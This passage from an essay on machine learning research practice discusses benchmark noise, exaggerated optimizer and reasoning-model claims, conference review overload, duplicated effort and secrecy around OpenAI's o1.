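|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.0 points | 3.8 points |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten attempts on exams this small, which would cut the false gain by about two-thirds. The researcher can report a false gain without being dishonest. Her code runs and she did get the score, but if anyone tests the winning variant again, its score will on average fall back to 28.7%.

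Reusing the same test inflates scores, and more attempts don't correct this. Each time a researcher keeps a change because it raised the test score, she fits the method a little more closely to those particular questions. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who watch the test score during training and stop when it peaks, or who train several times and publish only the best saved copy. They suspect that publishing only the best of several runs explains some results that nobody else can reproduce.

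Noise is a bigger problem where real improvements are rare. In Karpathy's overnight experiments, about 3% of changes helped. Suppose a group tests 1,000 changes with that success rate, recognizes 80% of the real improvements and wrongly accepts 5% of the useless changes. It will announce

30 × 0.8 = 24 real gains and 970 × 0.05 ≈ 49 false ones

so two-thirds of its announcements will be wrong. If it accepted only one useless change in a thousand, as in Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun, there would be about one false gain among the 24 real ones. The group would have to repeat each experiment more often to keep recognizing 80% of the real improvements.

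### Claimed and measured speedups for optimizers

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, although many papers claim to have beaten it. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten rivals. Eight supposedly train a model twice as fast as AdamW, one 1.4 times as fast and one three times as fast.

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including several from that list, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models with up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned every optimizer the same way, adjusting one setting at a time until no further adjustment helped. They estimated the best settings for the largest model from the trend in the smaller ones.

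| Optimizer | Claimed speedup over AdamW | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4× | about 1.3× on small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| MARS and Cautious AdamW | 2× | under 1.2×, the average for optimizers of their type |

Much of the exaggeration came from a weak baseline. Several of the original papers used AdamW with settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 model, including a poorly chosen learning rate. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as those claimed for most rival optimizers.

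Giving every optimizer identical settings would not have been fair either, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Stopping a comparison early can also mislead, because the ranking may change when the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

Muon's advantage is real but much smaller than its reputation suggests. A twofold speedup would halve the computation needed for a training run, whereas a 1.1-fold speedup saves about 9%. That still saves a lot of money on a large run, so Moonshot may have been right to adopt Muon.

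Careful comparisons can disagree too. In a comparison from about the same time by Semenov and others, MARS and another optimizer, AdEMAMix, did better than Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Their own experiments used much larger batches, which suited their hardware. Muon also lost its lead to Soap and another optimizer, Kron, when the models trained on at least eight times the usual amount of text. Studies may therefore correctly rank optimizers differently because they use different batch sizes and amounts of training text.

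### Claimed and measured gains in reasoning

Along with R1, DeepSeek released smaller reasoning models that anyone could download. Many groups tried to improve small open models with reinforcement learning, and by April 2025 Hochlehnert and colleagues had tested some of the results on the same hardware and software. The table gives the changes they measured on the AIME'24 and AIME'25 exams, averaged over ten attempts.

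| Model | Training added | Change on AIME'24 | Change on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS (three versions) | Reinforcement learning | +0.2 to +2.6 points | −1.0 to +2.4 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7 billion parameters) | Reinforcement learning | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| OpenThinker | Imitating worked solutions from a larger model | +18.2 | +18.7 |

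The developers of Open-RS reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no improvement distinguishable from chance. The developers had averaged 32 answers to each question, so a lucky single run cannot fully explain the discrepancy. Hardware may have contributed, since one Open-RS model's average score on AIME'24 varied by up to eight points when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it on five computing clusters.

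LIMR failed in a different way. Its ten-point gain on AIME'24 is about six times the statistical uncertainty in the comparison, so it was not luck, but the gain disappeared on the newer exam. More runs on AIME'24 would not have revealed this.

The same literature also contained real advances. DeepScaleR and OpenThinker improved about as much on the new exam as on the old one, and a reader who dismissed every paper on the subject would have missed them. These results also do not show that reinforcement learning is a weak method, because they cover small models and early recipes. Leading laboratories were already using it successfully on much larger models.

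Researchers complained about similar problems long before reasoning models existed. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) objected that researchers often made several changes at once and never tested which one had helped. It cites Melis and others, who tuned a series of increasingly complicated language models equally well and found that the plain LSTM from 1997 performed best. It also cites a 2009 review of search technology by Armstrong and others, who found that years of reported improvements over the same weak baselines had produced little overall progress.

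Lipton and Steinhardt also mention that the paper introducing Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, included a proof that later turned out to be wrong. Adam became the standard anyway. A flawed paper can still contain a useful method, so counting flawed papers overstates the damage they do.

### Parameter Golf

Parameter Golf, a contest held in 2026, showed how quickly good and bad ideas can spread when everybody's code is public. Contestants tried to make a language model predict text as accurately as possible. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 chips. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, more than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and the vast majority said they had used AI coding agents.

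Contestants built on each other's work, much as participants in the NanoGPT speedrun do. One strong entry combined two or three earlier winners and added changes that made a deeper model work. Another improved a previous contestant's compression method. Many entries made only small changes to the leading entries. OpenAI considers this often useful because it refined good ideas and spread them quickly.

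Copying also spread invalid ideas. Some entries got unusually good scores with methods that broke the rules, and other contestants' agents copied them and built on them. An agent that picks its starting point by score will tend to choose such an entry over a valid one. OpenAI does not say how many submissions were lost this way, so the damage is hard to judge.

At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for its staff to inspect by hand. It built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review, and it reran every entry on the record leaderboard. One contestant used a coding agent to run a news bulletin explaining the leading approaches, and others made tools for checking whether an entry followed the rules.

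OpenAI also kept a separate leaderboard for experimental work, where it valued technical interest more than score. Half of the entries still beat the basic model OpenAI supplied. A separate leaderboard may be a practical way to stop a public ranking from drawing everyone towards the same design.

Noise was manageable in Parameter Golf because someone reran the winning code before calling it a record. Conference reviewers seldom rerun code, and they have far more to read.

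### More papers than reviewers can handle

Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled in five years, growing about 18% a year, according to the conference's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to Voss's *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (2026).

ICLR has grown faster. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, an unofficial tally, gives the number of submissions for 2025, and ICLR (2026) gives the official number for 2026. Hiemstra (2026) gives a round figure of 60,000 for 2027. The post also includes a count by the researcher Denny Zhou, who found that the conference had received more submissions for 2027 than for all previous years combined.

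| Conference | Submissions |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 9,467 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 |
| ICLR 2025 | 11,672 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 (unofficial) |

The 2027 figure may include papers that the conference later threw out, whereas the official 2026 figure counts only valid ones. Even so, submissions probably more than doubled in a year.

For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 3.9 per submission. At that rate, 60,000 papers would need about 234,000 reviews. With the same workload per reviewer, that would take about 55,000 reviewers.

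Many of the extra papers come from people who cannot help review them. In explaining ICLR's 2027 submission policies, the organizers estimate that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. They rejected a quarter of these without review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer, though some were excellent. For 2027, authors may submit only one such paper and may be named on no more than 20 papers in total, but submissions still rose sharply.

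AI tools explain part of the increase. The organizers complain that people can now generate "paper-shaped objects" in fields they do not understand. In 2026 they found many submissions citing publications that did not exist, and rejected every paper in which at least three people had confirmed the problem. ICLR also reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper as separate work. NeurIPS now requires people to write submissions to its position paper track substantially themselves, though they may use AI in the research.

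arXiv has tightened its rules too. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, many of them little more than annotated lists, which AI had made easy to produce. Hicsonmez and colleagues add that arXiv now requires first-time authors to get an endorsement, and they connect this with fake and AI-written papers. For surveys and position papers, computer science has in effect gone back to waiting for peer review. Noise can therefore reduce openness as well as result from it.

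### How reliable the reviews are

To test how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper, NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of those papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. In both years, about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other.

Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would disagree on

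2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 38%

of them, so the reviewers did better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin. Some disagreement is reasonable. ICLR's organizers point out that reviewers judge both whether a paper is correct and whether it is important, and the second question is a matter of taste.

Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the 2014 and 2021 experiments, yet the committees agreed about as often in both, so growth alone did not make the decisions noticeably more random. But both experiments took place before AI could write a plausible paper or review, and they may be a poor guide to a conference with 60,000 submissions.

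Reviewers now use AI as well. ICLR ran two detection programs on its 2026 reviews and told senior reviewers which reviews both had marked as entirely machine-written. ICML set different rules about AI for different reviewers. Voss describes a study in which scores under those rules differed by only 0.002 points, either because reviewers ignored the rules or because AI assistance hardly changed their judgement. NeurIPS designed a better test for 2026, which randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to be reviewed without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and more structured guidance.

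Average review scores at ICLR fell from 5.12 in 2025 to 4.21 in 2026, according to Paper Copilot. The two years are not comparable, so the drop is not evidence of worse papers. In the 2026 cycle, ICLR restored all scores to what they had been before authors replied to their reviews, and those replies often raise scores. It did this after someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and after reports of threats and attempts at collusion.

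### Whether large fields get stuck

A field could publish too many papers even if all of them were correct. Johan Chu and James Evans argued this in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of the most-cited papers also changed less, and a new paper was less likely to ever join it.

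They suggest two reasons. Readers who cannot keep up rely on well-known papers, and so many new ideas compete for attention that few can gradually gain a following. If this is right, a field's leading ideas could change more slowly even as it publishes more papers. The evidence is correlational, and citations measure attention better than they measure progress.

The history of AdamW fits their account. It remained the standard while researchers claimed in many papers to have optimizers twice as fast, and Wen and colleagues think that unfair comparisons also delayed the adoption of optimizers that were better. An engineer who has seen several such claims fail has good reason to ignore the next one, even if it is true.

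Overall, though, machine learning does not seem to have stagnated. The transformer, published in 2017, replaced the LSTM within a few years, when the field was already large and growing fast.

Benchmarks may protect the field from this noise. A newcomer with a much better score can get noticed without first building a following, as AlexNet did in 2012. Muon got noticed in a similar way, through a record that anyone could rerun. Weak baselines and results from single runs make scores less reliable, so they weaken this protection as well as waste readers' time.

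### Whether open code makes up for the noise

Defenders of openness can reply that these errors are known only because the work was public. Hochlehnert and colleagues could test the reasoning models because their developers had released the weights. They published their corrections less than three months after R1's release, faster than a biology paper typically gets from preprint to journal. Wen and colleagues released their code and training logs in Marin's public repository, so anyone who doubts their AdamW settings can try others.

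A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a third of announced gains are real, as in the earlier example, and a group needs two months to build on one and find out whether it works. If the group trusts every announcement, it spends 3 × 2 = 6 months for each real gain. If it has the code and first spends a week (0.25 months) rerunning each result properly, it needs only

3 × 0.25 + 2 = 2.75 months

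because it drops the two false gains early. Without the code, suppose it must first spend another month and a half rebuilding each method. Then checking takes

3 × 1.75 + 2 = 7.25 months

and the group would do better to take its chances. Noise is therefore much cheaper in a field that shares code, and the most damaging combination is fast publication without it. About half of the papers at the main conferences are in that position.

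Even with the code, a reader cannot tell how much luck went into choosing the winning variant, because the 19 that lost are not included. Hicsonmez and colleagues also warn that the code may not do what the paper describes, and that some programs train on the test data by mistake. They want authors to submit their training logs and the model's raw answers so that a reviewer could recompute the score. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, the check took about five minutes for a simple case and up to an hour for a harder one. It would catch honest mistakes, though someone determined to cheat could forge the files.

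Finding errors also does not stop people from repeating them. In 2021, Schmidt and others showed that unequal tuning accounted for most of the claimed advantages of new optimizers. Four years later, Wen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion and called fair tuning "the exception" in this kind of research.

It is hard to say how much of the noise openness causes, but fields that publish more slowly have plenty of it too. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,600 researchers from various sciences, more than 70% of whom had tried and failed to reproduce somebody else's experiment. Psychology published mainly in peer-reviewed journals and still had a crisis over unreliable findings. Researchers in all these fields need publications to get jobs and grants, and a positive result is easier to publish than a negative one.

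Openness is an even less likely explanation for the rise in submissions. Researchers were posting preprints and code long before 2026, and no change in those habits could explain ICLR's one-year jump. The organizers blame growth in the number of researchers, competition for jobs and, more recently, AI. People submit mainly because acceptance helps their careers, and it would still do so without preprints. ICLR even uses openness to discourage weak papers, by publishing rejected submissions with their authors' names.

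Openness makes some kinds of noise worse. Public tests become less reliable because everyone uses them, which is probably part of what happened with AIME'24. Shared code lets a mistake spread within hours, as in Parameter Golf. Preprints reach readers before reviewers, so an exaggerated claim can attract followers before it attracts criticism. But given how often two NeurIPS committees disagree, waiting for reviewers would filter out only some of these claims, and it would delay good papers just as long.

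Some people who read drafts of Lipton and Steinhardt's paper suggested that a noisy field may advance faster than a careful one. They compared it to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which takes many rough steps based on small samples of data and usually reaches a good solution sooner than a method that computes each step exactly. The AlexNet paper, for example, introduced several techniques without testing them separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important that waiting for those tests might not have been worth it.

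Lipton and Steinhardt accept that this is sometimes true, but reply that their standards often require only a few more days of experiments and more careful writing. Running a small model ten times on a 30-question exam takes very little time. Tuning the baseline as thoroughly as the new method takes longer, but seldom as long as a journal review. Machine learning researchers could do both and still publish months earlier than biologists who wait for a journal.

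## Duplicated effort: parallel work, unpublished failures and secrecy

Premise 5 also requires the gains from openness to exceed the losses from duplicated effort. Openness could increase those losses, for example if a public leaderboard leads many groups to pursue the same idea. It could also reduce them, because when results are kept secret, groups may spend time rediscovering what another group already knows.

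### When repetition is waste

Duplicated effort is plainly wasteful only when groups repeat each other's work without knowing it. Groups may also repeat work on purpose to check a result, as Wen and colleagues did when they retested ten optimizers, or compete for the same goal using different methods.

It can be hard to tell accidental repetition from competition. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) describes the field as inefficient because so many people work on the same problems. Its example is GoogLeNet and VGG, image-recognition networks that separate groups developed at the same time. Both were much deeper than earlier networks, but VGG stacked simple layers of small filters, while GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side. Researchers therefore learned that depth helped in two quite different designs, which neither group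 could have shown alone.

Karl and colleagues are more worried about unreported failures. Two groups that succeed with the same method will, at worst, produce two similar papers, but any number of groups may try a method that fails if nobody reports the failure.

### Twenty teams and twenty ideas

Suppose 20 teams each pick one of 20 equally promising ideas at random, and all start on the same day. The expected number of ideas that at least one team tries is

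20 × (1 − (19/20)²⁰) ≈ 12.8

so about 7.2 team efforts repeat another team's work, and 7.2 ideas go untried.

Publishing results helps only when teams start at different times. These teams all choose their ideas before there are any results to read, so even immediate publication would not help them. Suppose instead that the starts are spread evenly over a year, each experiment takes two months, and every team publishes its result, good or bad. Later teams then avoid any idea with a published result.

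| What a team can see when it chooses | Ideas tried | Repeated efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Results, six months after each experiment ends | about 13.3 | about 6.7 |
| Results, half a month after each experiment ends | about 15.7 | about 4.3 |
| Every other team's plans | 20 | 0 |

Publishing within half a month prevents about 40% of the repeats, compared with less than 10% for publishing after six months. This advantage of early release depends on teams publishing their failures. If only one idea in 20 works and teams publish only successes, later teams can rule out almost no ideas, and the number of ideas tried stays close to 12.8.

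A visible success can make the overlap worse. If it draws ten of the teams to one idea and the other ten choose at random from the remaining 19, the teams try only about nine ideas in total. In Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, contestants who could see each other's code similarly converged on fewer approaches. The ten teams drawn to the successful idea may still do useful work, since each may improve it in a different way.

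Sharing research plans prevents the most duplicated work, but plans are also the riskiest thing to share. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) includes an account from a mathematics group that showed unfinished work to a visiting student. The visitor later sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems, which the group had deliberately been working on without much AI. Another respondent loved sharing ongoing work but was now afraid to. These are individual accounts, but they suggest that with AI, a rival who hears a plan may be able to act on it in an afternoon instead of months.

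AI agents could also increase accidental repetition. The calculation assumes that teams choose at random, whereas agents running the same model will probably tend to think of the same ideas. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, warns that groups risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel, because many are likely to use loops like Karpathy's on the same kind of program. But their prompts and strategies will differ, so the paper recommends combining the results.

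### How often researchers make the same discovery

The largest attempt to measure simultaneous discovery in machine learning covers 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for pairs of papers from the same year, with no author in common, that had nearly identical influence on later work, as measured by their positions in the network of later citations. The first search produced 483,809 pairs, but most looked similar only because the papers had hardly any citations. After Huang required each paper to have at least three citations and a clear topic, 162 pairs remained, and only four of them consisted of papers on the same topic.

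Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics and suggests that preprints may be the reason. If a group posts its idea months before a conference deadline, a second group can cite it instead of rediscovering it. Huang's other two explanations are that one of two similar papers may come to be seen as the original over nine years, and that papers may look alike simply because they target the same benchmark.

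The measurement is too weak to support much of this. The one same-topic pair that passed Huang's full check consists of a method for finding which measurements matter when a robot fits objects together and a benchmark for safe handling of objects by robot hands. These don't sound like the same discovery. Huang's check also requires that neither paper cite the other. In the physics comparison, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) examined 80 highly cited candidates and counted 34 as independent simultaneous discoveries because their authors mentioned the rival work. Huang's check would reject many such pairs.

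Neither method can detect a project that a research group abandoned after seeing someone else's preprint, because there is no second paper to count. The group may still have lost months of work.

Structural biology has much better records. Researchers who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins must deposit each structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The structure stays hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the deposit and publication dates to find races in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before either could see the other's.

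They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. If one project per race would have been enough, the surplus was

3,279 − 1,611 = 1,668 projects

or 2.5% of the total. The true share of duplicated projects must be higher, because this count leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything. The field is also unusually secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated a preprint before journal publication. Machine learning has no comparable register of unpublished work, so nobody knows whether its preprints keep the figure lower.

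### The cost of being second

Being scooped, or beaten to publication, does less harm than scientists think. Hill and Stein found that a scooped paper received 21% fewer citations than the paper published first, or 44% of the pair's total. Most of the loss came from publication in a less prominent journal. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was 4%.

| | What structural biologists expected | What the records show |
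|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

The effect on careers is more serious, especially for novices. Scooped scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations, with a loss of 34% for novices and 16% for veterans. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the teams, since the outcome of a race is not random, though Hill and Stein found that winners were hard to predict.

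Some scooped teams changed their projects so that they no longer duplicated the winning team's work. Teams scooped after their first experiments but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit it than teams scooped later. Many used the time to add structures or study what the protein does, and some built on the winning team's result.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that competition also lowers quality. They used facts known before a project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations the protein's structure would attract. Structures near the top for predicted citations were 60% more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Teams also finished the top structures more than two months faster, and those structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on measured quality.

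Hill and Stein tested whether the link between importance and poor quality arises because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and who cared less about publishing first. The link was weaker in those groups, as it should be if competition is the cause. In a survey experiment, researchers from several sciences also said they would work faster and do fewer checks on a project they believed was competitive.

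Other teams eventually produced better versions of most of the poor structures, but they usually had to run a completely new experiment. At about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion if the price per structure is allowed to vary. At $120,000 each, the 1,668 surplus projects would have cost about $200 million. The two estimates cover different periods and the surplus is an undercount, but rushing to avoid being scooped may well have cost more than the duplication.

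Machine learning researchers can often fix a rushed result cheaply by rerunning the code, but not when a training run costs millions of dollars. When teams are racing to the same result, preprints end the race sooner, which saves the losing team some months of wasted work, but they also let a team claim priority before its work is ready.

Conferences have tried to reduce the pressure to publish first. NeurIPS and ICLR generally tell reviewers to treat papers that came out in the few months before the submission deadline as concurrent work, so authors need not compare their method with them. Some journals go further. According to *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023), the publishers PLOS and eLife have policies that protect authors whose competitors publish first, and the editors of *Genetics* say that competing studies often complement each other. Such rules reduce the penalty for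 coming second and should reduce rushing, but they do little to stop two groups from starting the same project.

### Rebuilding what OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is an example of how secrecy can cause duplication. The company withheld the details of the model's training and hid its reasoning. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) explains that users of the September 2024 preview could see only the length of the reasoning and the final answer.

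A team based mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started trying to work out o1's method on the day OpenAI released the model. The team reported on its first four weeks, including the setbacks, in *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) because it wanted to "reduce the total collective cost of trial-and-error in the world". It built a tree of possible solution steps, with a model to grade each step, and turned the tree into long worked solutions with the wrong turns left in. Training on 327 of these solutions raised the score on a mathematics test by about eight percentage points more than training on direct solutions did. The team considered this kind of training the most important part of o1 that it had decoded.

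By November the team had changed course. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes training a model to imitate answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, which the team had prompted to expand its summaries into full reasoning. The resulting model beat o1-preview on the AIME mathematics exam. But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), another attempt to map a route to o1, points out that o1-mini also beat o1-preview on that exam, so the new model did not necessarily outperform the one it imitated. The same paper describes Open-o1, a project that released training examples without making clear where they came from. Such a dataset helps other groups train a model but doesn't help them understand the method.

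About four months after o1, DeepSeek published a much simpler method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding a model only for correct answers in the right format. The model's average score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it learned to check its work and try other approaches without first being shown examples. DeepSeek also reported two failed approaches, using a model to grade each step and searching through a tree of steps, which were much like those the Shanghai team had tried first.

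Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely o1's training resembled R1's. If the two were similar, a paragraph from OpenAI could have saved several groups months of work. Those groups would still have needed a lot of computing power to use the method. DeepSeek's experiment ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempted answers in each, or about 5.3 million in total, many of them very long.

DeepSeek withheld its training data, which led to another round of efforts to rebuild it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) lists eight public datasets for teaching smaller models to reason. Their creators made most of them by collecting problems and having R1 solve them. Together the datasets contain about 2.7 million examples, compared with 800,000 in DeepSeek's private set, and many of the problems come from the same sources. The table compares four of the datasets by the AIME scores of the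 32-billion-parameter models trained on them.

| Dataset | Examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (private) | 800,000 | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | about 79,000 | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% |

Repeating the work taught researchers that far fewer examples could be enough, which they might not have learned from DeepSeek's data alone. Light-R1 kept only difficult mathematics problems and matched the results of a dataset about 18 times as large, at least on a mathematics exam. A group with all 800,000 of DeepSeek's examples would have had less reason to find out how few it needed. The comparison is rough because the projects started from different versions of the base model, and only the Light-R1 and LIMO reports mention properly removing test questions from the training data.

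Reasoning training still causes duplicated work. Feuer says that very little high-quality data for it is public, so other new laboratories have bought private datasets and hired large engineering teams to build their own training software. Several companies are presumably paying to build much the same thing. The established laboratories may also be repeating each other's failed experiments, but nobody can count experiments that are never made public.

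### Publishing failures

Karl and colleagues want conferences to accept more negative results. They compare the research community to a learning algorithm that never receives negative feedback. Authors can already publish a paper showing that a well-known method fails, but it is much harder to publish a new method that does not beat the old ones.

The existing outlets for negative results in machine learning are small. As of 2024, one online journal had seen little activity for years, while a NeurIPS workshop called *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* and a similar workshop for language research were still running. Karl and colleagues offer no evidence that any of these outlets has reduced duplication.

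In an economic model by Bobtcheff and others, researchers prefer to publish their failures as long as competition is not too fierce. A winner-takes-all race removes that incentive, because a rival who learns of a dead end can avoid it and may finish first. Structural biologists greatly overestimate what they lose by coming second, so more accurate information might make them more willing to share. Machine learning researchers may have the same misconception, but nobody seems to have checked.

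Many unsuccessful papers are already public. In Huang's data, 71% of the 24,900 papers that ICLR rejected did not reappear elsewhere under a similar title, but anyone can read them on the conference's reviewing site. However, researchers usually claim in rejected papers that their methods work, so these papers are a poor guide to what fails.

A published failure can also mislead. In the speedrun experiments, Prime Intellect's agents often tested a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate, and gave up on promising ideas too early. The company's example is Soap, which the agents gave up on in the first run but which was part of both agents' best recipes by the last. Suppose a careless test misses a good idea 40% of the time. If everyone believes the result of a single test, the idea has a 40% chance of being abandoned. Two independent tests would both miss it only 0.4² = 16%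 of the time. Some accidental repetition is therefore useful, and a report of a failure needs to include the settings and logs so that readers can judge how thorough the test was.

### Marin's public plans

Karl and colleagues say that preregistration, or publishing a plan before running an experiment, has not caught on in machine learning, partly because the field moves fast and researchers need to stay flexible.

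Marin's example suggests that this problem is manageable. Marin records every experiment on a public discussion page and invites outsiders to run their own. Hall reports that a 129-billion-parameter model finished within 1% of the loss the laboratory had publicly predicted. The 535-billion-parameter run, whose plan and prediction were also public, finished its main training on November 5, 2026, according to Dial. That was almost four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced.

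Other groups can reuse much of the work behind these runs. To decide how often a model should see each kind of text, Marin trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and measured how well they did. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) links to the code and the data from these experiments. A laboratory with similar text could start from those results instead of training its own 1,000 models.

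Marin's mistakes are useful too. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes an unexpected shift in the training loss near the end of the run. The method of shuffling the training text caused the shift, and a different method fixed it completely. Someone who sees the same shift can now check the shuffling method first.

No one has counted the experiments that other groups have skipped because of Marin, so the savings are only plausible. Marin is also unusual in having little to lose if others copy its plans, since it belongs to a non-profit and ran its largest model on donated computing power. If a company that sells access to its models published as openly, it would give its rivals its plans and a list of mistakes to avoid.
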